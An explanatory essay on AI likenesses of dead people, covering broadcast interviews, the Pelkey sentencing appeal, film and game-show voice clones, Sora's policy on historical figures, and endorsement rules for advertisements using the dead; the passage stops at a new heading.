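In *Roadrunner*, an AI clone of Anthony Bourdain's voice read aloud an e-mail he had written. Others have made AI likenesses of dead people speak lines those people never wrote, in a radio interview, a podcast, a campaign for gun control and a criminal court.

### Reading, adapting and inventing

Reading aloud keeps the dead person's written or dictated words and adds only a voice or a face. Adapting changes the wording, for instance by shortening a diary, translating a speech or joining passages from several letters, but every statement still rests on something the person wrote or said. Inventing means attributing to the person at least one opinion, memory or promise that has no such source, however plausible it is.

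Scriptwriters can tell whether they are reading, adapting or inventing by noting a source beside every line. If they could truthfully put quotation marks around each line, the recreation is a reading. Lines that paraphrase a source make it an adaptation, and a line with no source is invented. The BBC's 2025 writing classes with a digitally reconstructed Agatha Christie, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions, were an adaptation. Christie never taught such a course, but scholars assembled the lessons from her letters, interviews and other writings.

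A recreation can mislead even when every line has a source. Suppose a novelist told an interviewer in 1950 that she never planned a book, and told another in 1970 that she planned every chapter. A recreation that repeats only the later remark hides that she changed her mind.

The EU's icons and labels that read only "made with AI" apply equally to all of these cases because they don't identify the source of the words. A more useful label would name whoever wrote the words and what they worked from.

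| Where the words came from | A label that would make this clear |
|---|---|
| The person's own text, unchanged | "From her letter to her sister, May 1985. The voice is an AI copy." |
| The person's own text, altered | "Our scriptwriter adapted this from her letters and interviews. The voice is an AI copy." |
| A new text by somebody else | "Her brother wrote this speech. She never said it. The voice and face are AI copies." |
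| A new text by software | "A computer program made up these answers. She never gave them, and the voice is an AI copy." |

Phrases such as "inspired by" or "in the spirit of" would again blur the difference between careful abridgement and pure invention, because a maker could apply them to either.

### Three interviews

In October 2024 OFF Radio Kraków, a publicly funded Polish station, relaunched with AI-generated presenters. It had let about a dozen journalists go in August, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*, though its head denied that AI was the reason. One of the new presenters interviewed Wisława Szymborska, a Nobel-winning poet who had died in 2012. The editor-in-chief of Radio Kraków, the parent broadcaster, said his staff wrote the questions, AI software suggested how Szymborska would have answered, and the staff then modelled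 her voice to speak the replies.

Radio Kraków disclosed on its website that it was making the programme with AI tools, and described a presenter as a fictional character. But its announcement of the interview promised "a conversation with" Szymborska in which she had "shared her thoughts on Korean literature", according to the English version in Gamepressure's *Radio Lays Off Journalists and “Hires” AI, Then Interviews Nobel Laureate*. Anyone who knew when Szymborska died could work out that she had no thoughts about Han Kang, the South Korean novelist who had just won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature.

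The station also promised Szymborska's account of the moment she learned of her Nobel Prize. She won it in 1996 and had years to describe that day, so listeners could easily have taken an invented memory for a real one. Even an accurate general notice about AI left them to guess whether the station had drawn on something she once said.

Michał Rusinek, who runs the foundation that manages Szymborska's estate, reportedly gave permission for the use of her voice. He later called the AI-generated interview "horrible" and complained that it made her sound "bland" and "naïve", according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. He also thought she might have found the experiment funny. His reaction shows that an estate can permit the use of a voice and still object to the words, so makers who want its consent to invented speech should show it the finished words.

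TVP World's *Polish radio station withdraws AI shows a week after backlash* reports how the experiment ended. The Szymborska interview was probably not the only cause, because the public was also angry about the journalists.

The British podcast *Virtually Parkinson* met a milder response. Its AI host recreates Sir Michael Parkinson, a television interviewer who died in August 2023. Deep Fusion Films based the host on his career, including more than 2,000 interviews, and promised "completely unscripted" conversations with living guests, according to its press release, *AI-powered Michael Parkinson podcast to launch, working with family estate*. The first episode appeared in January 2025, with the singer Jason Derulo as the guest.

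Parkinson's son Mike was central to the production team, according to Emmott's *Chat Show GPT*, so he could follow what the software produced in a way that Rusinek apparently did not. Digital Watch's *AI podcast revives Sir Michael Parkinson* reports that the family wanted listeners to know the voice was an AI creation, and the podcast's title strongly hinted at this. The format also put fewer opinions in Parkinson's mouth, because an interviewer mostly asks questions.

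The podcast still relied on Parkinson's reputation. Benjamin Field, the producer, wrote that it would examine people's dealings with AI through the lens of a "trusted media figure". Parkinson had earned that trust with questions he chose himself. The AI host not only asked questions but also promoted the series on BBC radio. According to The Ankler, it began, "I'll be honest with you," then claimed not to know how the technology worked. The joke was obvious, but the producers could have used the same voice to recommend something more serious.

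Jim Acosta's interview with an AI version of the Parkland victim Joaquin Oliver went further because it concerned a political dispute. It aired on 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, after his parents approached Acosta. A New York company had made the avatar, and Joaquin's father, Manuel, told The Daily Beast that he had supplied his son's writings, including short stories.

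Nobody hid that Joaquin was dead or that the avatar was artificial. When Acosta asked about gun violence, the avatar recommended "stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement" and then asked what he thought, according to Grabien's transcript, *Jim Acosta Interviews an AI Version of a Parkland Shooting Victim*. Joaquin's stories may have shaped the avatar's manner, but a chatbot might give this recommendation on behalf of almost anyone, and a listener could not trace any of it to him.

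Jim Acosta knew he was talking to an AI avatar, yet he told Manuel Oliver, "I really felt like I was speaking with Joaquin," as FOX 13 Seattle's *Ex-CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviews AI avatar of deceased Parkland shooting victim* reports. So more disclosure would hardly have changed his impression. But a notice that a program had made up the answers might have helped his viewers, some of whom could have thought that Joaquin had left behind views on gun laws.

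### The Pelkey appeal

Stacey Wales wrote every word of the message that an AI likeness of her brother, Christopher Pelkey, delivered at the sentencing of his killer, Gabriel Paul Horcasitas. She had struggled to write her own statement but could imagine his, she told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025). The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, hesitated when she heard of the video because she knew of no precedent in an Arizona court. She said Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format, according to The Copper Courier.

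Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that, despite the notice at the start, Wales's script had the figure call the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. Judge Todd Lang seems to have accepted this. He praised the forgiveness as genuine and remarked, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Lang was drawing a conclusion about Pelkey from something Wales had left out of her script.

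Lang imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. The defence had asked for seven years and prosecutors for nine, or nine and a half according to some 2025 reports.

On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but vacated his sentence and ordered a new sentencing. He had argued that the lifelike recreation gave imagined statements an authority they did not deserve. Because he had not objected at the original hearing, he had to meet the harder test of fundamental error (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*).

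The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had kept to the spirit of a statement he had written himself, which another brother read in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

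The judges compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose* that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The *Rose* court had thought the photographs came close to the limit of what a sentencing judge should see, but they recorded a real moment, while the video showed what Wales imagined. The panel held that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between a family's belief about the victim and the victim's own opinions, and concluded, "No disclaimer could cure that error."

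The video shown at the original hearing contained both Pelkey's real words and invented ones. The panel allowed the genuine footage and objected only to the synthetic part. Wales, who wrote the script, says she will read it aloud at the new sentencing before the same judge, Lang, if the court lets her. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*.

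The panel's finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is the most doubtful part of the decision. A message of forgiveness seems more likely to shorten a sentence than to lengthen it. Lang might also have imposed the maximum without the video. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people sent written statements on Pelkey's behalf, in addition to the ten speakers. The panel admitted that the record does not show precisely how the video affected Lang, but had no doubt that it played a part. A forgiving victim may make a killing look worse, which would explain how a kind message could lead to a harsher sentence.

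### Borrowed authority

Wales told Gault that she meant to sway the judge and saw nothing wrong with that. She argued that nobody leaves a cinema complaining that a film was too powerful, and that a family has only a two-hour hearing to convey a 37-year life. She also compared AI video to early photography, which American courts took about 15 years to accept. Families can also argue that a defendant may address the judge at sentencing but the person he killed cannot.

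Manuel Oliver said he was not trying to bring his son back, and that hearing Joaquin's voice was "worth it, no matter the criticism". He and Wales knew their relatives far better than any judge or journalist, and their inferences deserve consideration.

Critics object to the form those inferences took. One commenter quoted by TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, accused Acosta of accepting deepfakes "as long as the AI puppet says words that agree with his politics". The commenter was plainly partisan, but the same objection would apply to an avatar with the opposite politics. If Joaquin's parents had disagreed about gun laws, each could have commissioned an avatar from the same stories and posts to argue their own side, and viewers could not have told from either performance which parent was right.

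Manuel Oliver could say, "I believe my son would have wanted stricter laws," and listeners would weigh his knowledge of his son, along with his grief and his politics. If an avatar of his son, Joaquin, says "I believe" instead, listeners lose sight of the father and seem to hear from a witness. Any extra persuasive force comes from Joaquin, who never agreed to be used this way and whom the audience cannot question.

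Actors have long spoken invented lines for the dead, and Manuel Oliver had toured with a play about his son earlier that year. But audiences of plays and documentary re-enactments can see that somebody is acting.

People could give this authority before they die. A dying campaigner might authorise her daughter to write new speeches for her likeness on named subjects, much as an organisation authorises a spokesperson. The audience would still need to know that the daughter wrote them. Pelkey and Joaquin Oliver could not do this because neither could foresee his killing. Families may want a victim's forgiveness more than any other words, but someone killed suddenly cannot leave a statement of forgiveness.

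The objection is weaker when nobody treats the words as evidence of what the dead person thought, as with most of the AI Parkinson's questions. Memorial chatbots also invent speech, but a widow reading her husband's simulated replies at home is not presenting them to a court or to voters.

### Rules for courts and newsrooms

Trial judges throughout Arizona must follow the Pelkey ruling unless the state's supreme court overturns it. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but need not follow it. It governs what a judge may rely on in sentencing, so it does not stop families from showing such videos at memorials or in campaigns.

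Federal courts are working on the separate problem of fake recordings. In June 2026, Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reported that a federal judge in New York was developing policies on phony audiovisual material. A rule that tests whether a recording is genuine would not have caught the Pelkey video, because nobody presented it as a real recording. Most federal rules of evidence also do not apply at sentencing. Courts that want to follow Arizona need a rule about attribution. It could let families speak in their own names, play real recordings and read out what the dead person wrote, but bar them from having a likeness speak new words in the first person.

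Reporters Without Borders and its partners published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism in November 2023, before any of these broadcasts. Under this voluntary standard, media outlets should not use AI to impersonate real people realistically. On a plain reading, the charter rules out the Szymborska interview and probably Acosta's as well, since it makes no exception for an estate's permission or a parent's wishes.

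A newsroom could still report on such an avatar without treating it as a source. Acosta also interviewed Manuel Oliver in the same programme. He could have interviewed only him, played a short clip of the avatar, introduced as the parents' work, and asked Oliver which of its opinions his son had ever expressed.

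## What do studios and video apps owe the dead and their viewers?

Actors speak invented lines, so recreating an actor in a drama or game show does not mislead viewers about what the person believed. It can still mislead them about the person's work, because someone who hears a dead comedian in a new programme may credit him with a performance he never gave and think less of him if it is poor. Actors also shape their careers by turning parts down, which a dead actor cannot do.

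### Gene Wilder's voice

Gene Wilder, who died in 2016, played Willy Wonka in the 1971 film *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*. In September 2026 Netflix released *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*, a competition in which 12 pairs of contestants play for $3 million on sets modelled on the film's. A clone of Wilder's voice hosts the show, explaining the rules and taunting the players.

ElevenLabs cloned Gene Wilder's voice for Netflix's *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*, according to Howard (2026) in *Netflix Facing Wonka Reality Show Backlash After Using AI*. Wilder's widow, Karen B. Wilder, gave the production access to her collection of his recordings and audiobooks, as Stern (2026) reports in *Is That Really Gene Wilder's Voice in 'Wonka's The Golden Ticket'?*. The showrunners said they had weighed every sentence and its intonation. The clone speaks new lines, and a Daily Beast reporter heard it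 announce that the losing team would say goodbye to anyone still trapped on its side (*Wild Secrets Revealed From Netflix's Bonkers New Wonka Show*).

Karen Wilder gave permission on behalf of the estate. In a statement that Netflix published in *Wonka's The Golden Ticket Opens the Chocolate Factory for New Competition Series* (2026), she praises her husband's gift for bringing people joy and calls the series a celebration of what he brought to the role. She does not claim there that he would have agreed. Many viewers objected on this point. One, quoted by Boyd (2026) in *Why Wonka's The Golden Ticket recreated Gene Wilder's voice with AI*, wrote, "He never agreed to have his voice cloned." Others trusted his widow, and one pointed out, in a reply quoted by Howard, that Wilder had loved her.

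In 2005 an interviewer asked Wilder about Tim Burton's new film of the same story, and he called it "an insult" and said it was "all about money", as Ring (2026) recalls in *Netflix's new Wonka show uses an AI Gene Wilder voice*. That film put another actor in his part, and he might have felt differently about a series that honoured his own performance. But his complaint about motives applies at least as well to a game show, so the public evidence leans against the clone. Karen Wilder, who was married to him for 25 years, may know more about his wishes, but she has not said publicly what he told her. Netflix had the permission it needed from the estate, but much weaker grounds for thinking Wilder would have liked the result.

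Early in the first episode, on-screen text states that Wilder's voice "has been recreated with the consent of Mr. Wilder's estate", as Eddy (2026) reports in *‘Wonka’s The Golden Ticket’ Is Moronic*. Viewers can tell from this that he is dead and that his estate agreed. The text does not mention AI, so someone who had missed the publicity could suppose that an impressionist was speaking. The EU's lighter rule for evidently creative works would require the maker to disclose the use of AI. The notice could have read "An AI copy of Gene Wilder's voice speaks lines by our writers, with his estate's consent", which covers everything in about the same space.

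Hardly any of the critics thought they were hearing Wilder, so a better notice would not have satisfied them. Knowing the voice was a clone did not spoil it for everyone. Rusty Goffe, who played an Oompa Loompa in the 1971 film and returned for the series, called the voice "magical" and said he sometimes thought Wilder was on the set behind him. LADbible's *Gene Wilder's family responds to backlash over his AI voice* (2026) presents his remarks alongside those of *Variety*'s reviewer, who complained that a computer can copy Wilder's tone but not his comic timing. If the reviewer is right, the clone does Wilder a particular disservice, because much of his humor depended on timing.

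### Val Kilmer's last role

Val Kilmer agreed to more than Wilder did. The American film-makers Coerte and John Voorhees cast him as Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, in the historical drama *As Deep as the Grave*, but throat cancer kept him from shooting any scenes, according to GeekTyrant's *AI-Generated Val Kilmer Takes Center Stage in New Clip*. He died in 2025, aged 65. The brothers then recreated him with AI, working with his family and estate.

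A clip of an AI-generated Val Kilmer was shown at a conference on 2 December 2026, before a release planned for 2027, as reported in The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"*. Early reactions ranged from "impressive" to "soulless", according to Outlaw's article (2026), *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*.

He accepted the part, which is good evidence that he wanted to be in this film. He was also not hostile to this kind of technology, at least when it let him speak for himself. After throat surgery damaged his speech, he used a synthetic voice that the company Sonantic built from recordings of his work, as *Voices for the Voiceless* describes.

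But an actor who takes a part expects to play it. Kilmer got this one five years before he died, according to 24 Канал's Ukrainian report *Помер у 2025 році, але знову з'явиться на екранах*, when few people could have imagined software performing it for him. Sempere (2026), in *As deep as the grave*, says the recreation, made from archive images, voice recordings and family material, takes up about an hour of the three-hour film. The recreated Kilmer looks noticeably younger than he did at the end of his life. Everything Father Fintan does on screen is somebody else's guess about what Kilmer would have done, whereas Paul Walker had filmed half of *Fast and Furious 7* when he died, so its makers could match the rest to choices he had already made.

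The family's help makes that guess better informed, and relatives who knew he wanted the part can fairly say they are carrying out his wish. Their position is harder to defend if the filmmakers market the result as Kilmer's final performance. The credits could say that he was cast as Father Fintan and died before filming, and that the scenes were made with AI. They should also name any actor whose voice or movements drove the recreation.

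### Peter Cushing and the earlier promise

*Rogue One* (2016), a *Star Wars* film, followed that last practice. Peter Cushing, who played the villain Grand Moff Tarkin in the original 1977 film, died in 1994. For *Rogue One*, the actor Guy Henry performed the part on set, and effects artists gave him Cushing's face using conventional computer animation, since today's generative AI did not yet exist. The cast list names Henry as Tarkin, so anyone who read it could learn whose performance they had watched.

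The studio had permission from Cushing's estate, but a British company, Tyburn Film Productions, sued. Tyburn said that when Cushing agreed in 1993 to appear in a television film it was planning, he also promised that nobody would recreate him with special effects without Tyburn's consent. Because Britain has no general right in a person's likeness, Tyburn argued that the makers of *Rogue One* had been unjustly enriched by not paying for permission. The makers replied that they had not needed Tyburn's permission.

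In September 2024 a High Court judge refused to dismiss the claim before trial. He found Tyburn's case arguable but did not decide whether it was right, and said it was hard to define the boundaries of a developing area of law without examining the facts.

An estate can pass on only the rights it has. A performer may have made promises to a former producer, or signed a contract that allows or forbids later replicas, without the heirs knowing. Studios should therefore ask for old contracts as well as the estate's signature. Tyburn's contract with Cushing doesn't make his own wishes clear. He may have dreaded being recreated, or may simply have accepted the terms of a job.

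### What the actors' union negotiated

Living actors have their own stake in these decisions, because a studio could have hired one of them to play Father Fintan. In 2023 the union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for 118 days, partly over AI. The three-year film and television contract that ended the strike set terms for performers who had died.

- If a performer had agreed to a digital replica while alive, the agreement remained valid after death unless it set a limit.
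- If the performer had given no such consent, the producer had to get it from whoever was authorised to represent them.
- If the producer could not identify or find a representative, the union could decide.

Consent had to come with a reasonably specific description of the intended use, so a form in which an actor allowed "all future uses" would not have been enough. The parties bargained over the fee for replicas made from existing recordings without the performer's participation, and the contract set no minimum. Producers did not need consent where the First Amendment protected the use, for example in satire, docudramas and biographical works.

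The union's role as a last resort covers a case that publicity laws mostly ignore, in which a dead performer has nobody left to speak for them. The union may not be neutral, because its members lose work whenever a studio casts the dead, which gives it a reason to refuse. The same interest makes it harder to sway with money than an heir in debt.

But the contract accepted an heir's signature even if the performer would have hated the role, so Karen Wilder's consent would have met its standard. It covered scripted drama, while game shows come under other union agreements. Because it was a bargain between performers and producers, it gave audiences no right to a notice.

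### Sora's historical figures

Studios that recreate dead people at least have lawyers and a producer who can be sued. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released an app that let people make videos without either. Users typed a description, and Sora 2, the company's video model, generated a short, realistic video with sound that they could share in a feed like TikTok's. More than a million people downloaded the app within five days.

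OpenAI's video app required consent from living people, who had to record themselves before they could appear in a video and could choose who used their likeness. At launch, it also refused to animate photographs of people that users uploaded. But it let users depict "historical figures", including people who had died only recently. Users could therefore recreate famous dead people, whose likenesses the model had learned from its training material.

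Within days the feed contained clips of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and others of him fighting Malcolm X. Strangers sent Robin Williams's daughter Zelda videos of her father, and on 6 October she publicly asked them to stop, adding that he would not have wanted it. Bernice King wrote that she felt the same about her own father and asked people to "please stop."

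The clips carried a moving watermark, so viewers could in principle tell that they were artificial. This did little to comfort the families, who already knew the videos were fake. Within days, websites appeared that removed the watermark, so people who saw the clips elsewhere lost that protection.

OpenAI first said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block the use of those figures' likenesses, without saying how recent a death had to be. On 16 October, it announced in a joint statement with King's estate that it had paused all videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards. The statement acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said families should ultimately control how their relatives' likenesses are used. Representatives and estate owners could opt out.

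That left the dead with the least protection of any group on the app. Living people had to opt in, and after complaints from studios, OpenAI had promised owners of fictional characters something closer to an opt-in system.

The right to opt out also went to the estate, which may not be the family. Zelda Williams could plead with users, but her father, Robin Williams, had left his publicity rights to a charity. The app did not check for the restriction he had placed on those rights.

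OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, but its competitors have had to answer the same question. Their rules start from different concerns:

| Service | Rule about the dead | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Sora at launch | Users could depict historical figures | Nobody had a way to object in advance |
| Sora from mid-October 2025 | Users could depict them until a representative objected | The estate |
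| ElevenLabs' celebrity voices | The company makes agreements with estates before it offers a voice | The company |
| Google's generative AI tools | Users may not impersonate a person, "living or dead", in order to deceive, without disclosing it | The user |
| YouTube | Uploaders must disclose realistic AI content, and the site accepts privacy complaints on behalf of the dead | The uploader, then the family |

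Google's rule concerns deception, so its wording would allow a clearly labelled video of Robin Williams telling new jokes. ElevenLabs shows that asking first can work as a business. It cloned Wilder's voice with his estate's permission and, as Howard mentions, made a deal with the Stan Lee Universe to recreate the late Marvel Comics writer's voice and likeness. Negotiating over a few dozen stars is feasible, but it is much harder to get permission for every dead person that users of an app might describe.

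### Asking first or removing on request

Suppose a user posts a realistic AI clip in which a singer who died last year jokes about the illness that killed her. Half a million people watch it before her daughter hears about it. If the app removes videos on request, the daughter can have the clip deleted and perhaps stop new ones, but she cannot reach copies that people have saved or reposted, and she may have to write to several other companies. If the app requires her consent first, she can keep the clip from appearing there.

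Removal on request suits families with lawyers. King's estate got a response in about two weeks, which is quick compared with a lawsuit but slow for a social feed. The same rule does much less for families that do not follow the app, do not speak English or cannot prove their authority, and for dead people with no family. The company avoids the cost of finding the heirs, and families have to monitor the app instead.

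The case for removal on request is strongest for people who died long ago. A history teacher might want a realistic video of Abraham Lincoln delivering the Gettysburg Address. Lincoln's last undisputed descendant died in 1985, so a strict rule of asking first would either forbid the lesson or require the app to invent someone with the authority to consent. Asking first can also suppress criticism. A satirist should not need the grandchildren's permission to show a dead dictator confessing his crimes.

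Removal on request does not solve the problem of satire, however, because an estate can object to a fair joke as easily as to a cruel one. OpenAI also paused every depiction of King, which blocked insulting videos along with any clip a teacher might have made of him reading his own words. The takedown system in the NO FAKES bill would at least apply to particular replicas and let their makers contest a removal. Sora's users had no comparable way to defend a video of King after the pause.

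Time since death seems the best basis for deciding which recreations to allow. An app should refuse realistic recreations of people whose spouses, children or friends may still be alive, unless someone with authority has agreed. Relatives are most likely to be harmed in these cases, and there is usually somebody to ask. Users could recreate people who died longer ago if the videos were visibly labelled, and descendants or communities could object to particular videos. Any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. Seventy years, the Californian term, would protect King until 2038 but let teachers use recreations of Lincoln. A shorter period would hinder historians less but would expose some children to videos of their parents.

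Satire needs an exception during the protected period, though it rarely needs to be realistic. An obvious caricature of a recently dead politician can make the same point as a convincing replica, with less risk that someone will repost it as genuine. If a joke depends on realism, the user could submit the video for human review before it appears. Review would be slow and reviewers would sometimes make mistakes, but each decision would affect only one video, while a ban would block every video of that person.

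Asking for consent first also requires the company to know whom a video depicts. Its software can recognise King's name or face, but not a dead schoolteacher in a photograph that a former pupil uploads. If the pupil falsely claims to have her family's consent, the company will probably accept the claim. Even a company that asks first therefore needs a quick way to remove videos, open to relatives who own no publicity rights and have no lawyer.

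## May advertisers use the dead?

A fan's clip of a dead comedian telling new jokes misrepresents his work. If he holds up a tin of tea in the clip, it also implies that he likes the tea. Advertisers pay famous people mainly for that endorsement, which is harder to justify once the person has died.

### What an endorsement claims

The *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, applies the law to people who recommend products. An endorsement is any advertising message that consumers will probably take to express the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser, according to a copy of the text circulated by ANA (2024), an American advertisers' association. The endorser doesn't have to speak. In one of the FTC's examples, a famous golfer hits the advertised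 brand of golf ball in a commercial, and this counts as an endorsement even though she says nothing.

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, an advertiser may use a celebrity's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the celebrity "continues to subscribe to the views presented". The advertiser can check by asking at reasonable intervals, which depend on things like changes to the product or to its competitors. If the advertisement represents that the celebrity uses the product, the celebrity must have been using it when they endorsed it, and the advertiser must have good reason to believe that they still do.

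The FTC has long objected to advertisements that present old opinions as current. The law firm Proskauer describes decisions about testimonials in which customers seemed to say that they "now" got four more miles to the gallon, although they had written the testimonials five to six years before the advertisements ran.

The Guides are written with living endorsers in mind, so applying them to the dead means reasoning from their wording. The actress who refused all advertising has no present opinion of the perfume that her cloned voice advertises, so the company cannot periodically confirm one. On a literal reading, even a commercial that an endorser willingly filmed would have to stop running when she died. That seems too strict, because the rule exists to stop advertisers relying on opinions that people have abandoned, and someone who dies has not changed her mind. If a chef praised a knife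 she had used for thirty years, the old commercial stays truthful after her death as long as the knife is the same and viewers don't take her for a living customer. A new script can't be defended this way, because the dead person never held the opinion in it.

A company's best defense for using a dead woman in a perfume advertisement is that nobody believes she is recommending it. The law professor Mark Lemley has written that it is "hard to argue with a straight face" that dead people endorse products. If viewers agree, the advertisement falls outside the FTC's definition of an endorsement, and the honesty rules for endorsements don't apply. The FTC uses similar reasoning in an eCFR example where two unidentified shoppers discuss a detergent. It considers the scene too obviously fictional to be an endorsement.

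But the shoppers in that example are hypothetical. Real viewers may not know that the actress has died, and those who do may still conclude that she wore the perfume, or that her family is sure she would have liked it. The law professor Andrew Gilden, who quotes Lemley's remark in *Endorsing After Death*, thinks other scholars have accepted the point too readily. During 2020, accounts in the names of Whitney Houston, Jimi Hendrix and other dead stars were active online, and people argued over whether Ronald Reagan and the singer Tom Petty would have supported Donald Trump's campaign, which suggests that a dead person's approval still matters to people.

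The Guides are not binding, but an FTC rule in force since October 2024 is binding and carries fines. It forbids businesses from creating celebrity testimonials that misrepresent whether the person exists or has used the product. An advertisement in which a dead star says "I use it every morning" about a cream launched after her death would seem to break that rule if viewers believed her.

### Rules outside the United States

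The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the British advertising industry's code, which requires advertisers to handle references to the dead "with particular care to avoid causing offence or distress". The ASA has published few rulings under this rule, but advertisers have withdrawn several advertisements after informal action. It also ruled against DeadHappy, a life insurer that had used a picture of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, finding that the advertisement caused unjustified distress.

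The rule protects people who might be upset, so a tasteful recreation could satisfy it even if the dead person would have hated the product. The code's rule on testimonials is more useful here. Advertisers must hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine and contact details for the person who gave it, unless it is obviously fictitious. An advertiser can't have contact details for a dead person such as Audrey Hepburn, so a British company, like the American one, would have to argue that everybody could see the endorsement was made up.

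Many national advertising codes draw on the one published by the International Chamber of Commerce. Under that code, advertisers should not use testimonials that have become obsolete or misleading with time. The code does not settle whether heirs can supply a new opinion for someone who has died.

### From Fred Astaire to Albert Einstein

Advertisers were altering film of dead stars well before generative AI. In 1997 the vacuum cleaner brand Dirt Devil took a scene of Fred Astaire dancing with a hat rack and replaced the rack with one of its machines. His widow, Robyn Astaire, licensed the footage, but his daughter Ava objected.

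Galaxy, a British chocolate brand, went further in 2013 by creating a new performance. Twenty years after Audrey Hepburn's death, its advertisement showed a computer-generated version of her riding along the Italian coast and eating its chocolate. Her sons approved, and recalled that she had often spoken of loving chocolate. That is some evidence of her tastes, but it doesn't show that she would have recommended Galaxy.

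By 2021 the visual effects studio The Mill had recreated Albert Einstein for a British utilities campaign and the television painter Bob Ross for the soft drink Mountain Dew. Marketing Brew (2021) reported that both estates had agreed. In Ross's case, his former business partners' family controlled the rights, and his son had sued over them and lost. Saying that "the estate" approved an advertisement may therefore lead readers to think the dead person's family agreed, when a company made the decision.

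### Elis Regina drives a van

Volkswagen marked 70 years in Brazil in July 2023 with a two-minute film starring Elis Regina, a singer who died in 1982 at the age of 36. She drives an old Kombi van and sings a duet with her daughter, the singer Maria Rita, who drives the new electric version (Improve the News, *Volkswagen Uses AI to Resurrect Late Brazilian Singer in New Ad*, 2023). The song, "Como Nossos Pais" ("Like Our Parents"), was one of Regina's best-known recordings. The makers filmed another actress and replaced her face with Regina's, using AI trained on thousands of photographs and videos of the singer.

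Many Brazilians found the film moving and thanked the company for it. Others pointed out that Regina had opposed the military dictatorship that ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985, and that Volkswagen had been accused of collaborating with it. In 2020 the company had agreed to pay 36 million reais in a settlement over its conduct during the dictatorship.

Regina's children had consented, and Maria Rita was in the film, but viewers still complained to CONAR, the Brazilian advertising industry's self-regulatory council. Some thought that only Regina could have given permission. Others wanted the film to state that it used AI, or worried that children would confuse fiction with reality. CONAR opened a case, Representation 134/23. *The Challenge of Regulation of Deep Fakes*, by França Netto, Santos and Pimentel, treats it as a landmark for the legal questions that deepfakes raise.

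On 22 August 2023 CONAR's ethics council dismissed the complaints. Its members unanimously found that the film did not disrespect Regina, because her heirs had consented and she appeared doing something she had done in life. They split 13 to 7 over disclosure. The majority reasoned that no specific rule required a label and that the use of AI was evident from the film.

Regina did sing in life, but the council's first reason doesn't address the fact that the ad had her singing for Volkswagen. Viewers doubted that she would have sung for the company, not that she would have sung with her daughter, and her politics made the doubt reasonable. Her children may have had a good answer, such as that she had forgiven Volkswagen or never cared about it, but their consent alone doesn't show that she would have agreed.

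The majority's view of disclosure works for viewers who know that Regina died four decades before the electric van went on sale. A Brazilian teenager might not know that, and people well beyond Brazil have seen the film. The seven dissenting members had the better argument, since Volkswagen could easily have added a one-line disclosure.

The case led to little legal change. In *Family and Individual Consent in an AI-Generated Deleb Ad*, a master's thesis on dead celebrities ("delebs") in advertising, Greiffo (2025) reports that Brazil's Senate considered a bill to make advertisers disclose AI-made images and sound, but later shelved it. YouTube introduced a disclosure requirement in 2024, after the film's release, but the film still had no such notice when Greiffo wrote.

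### Greta Garbo sells bearings

The Swedish film star Greta Garbo retired in 1941, spent most of the next half-century avoiding photographers, and died in 1990. On 30 September 2026 the engineering company SKF released a 99-second advertisement in which an AI likeness of her explains how much energy the world loses to friction and promotes the company's magnetic bearings. The likeness says that she made one of her earliest films for SKF and is "back for my last".

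The line has some basis, because Garbo appeared at about 15 in a film that promoted Swedish industries abroad, including SKF. Reuters' *Swedish ball-bearing ad revives Greta Garbo with US, Chinese AI* (2026) explains how the company made its new version. Because of copyright, the makers described Garbo to the software in words instead of giving it any pictures of her. They trained the voice on one of her early films, with permission, and a human actor helped with its pacing. Garbo's family and estate collaborated.

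This method let SKF avoid licensing pictures from the film studios that own them. It makes little difference to Garbo's interests, because viewers recognise her whether the software worked from a film or from a written description of her blue eyes.

The blog post *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) sets out the evidence about her wishes. Garbo used to travel as "Harriet Brown", and the company that now holds her rights is Harriet Brown & Company. The advertisement ends with "I want to be alone", her famous line from *Grand Hotel* (1932). She complained to a friend that she had only ever wanted "to be let alone", meaning that she wanted to choose who had access to her. Craig Reisfield, a great-nephew who knew her and helps manage her legacy, was delighted with the likeness and would not rule out a film role for it.

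Reisfield could point out that Garbo kept working on film projects for about fifteen years after her last release, though none was made. That might support using her in a new film more than in a new commercial. The only sign that she would have advertised bearings is work she did as a teenager, and she spent her adult life limiting her exposure. The script makes this worse by joking about her request for privacy.

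SKF's film does little to deceive customers about its product. Nobody will believe that Garbo used magnetic bearings, and the figure for energy lost to friction is true or false regardless of who recites it. Hepburn's chocolate advertisement was more likely to mislead, because viewers could easily believe that she ate the chocolate. But SKF's film may still wrong Garbo, and a rule written only to prevent deception would miss that.

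### How consumers respond

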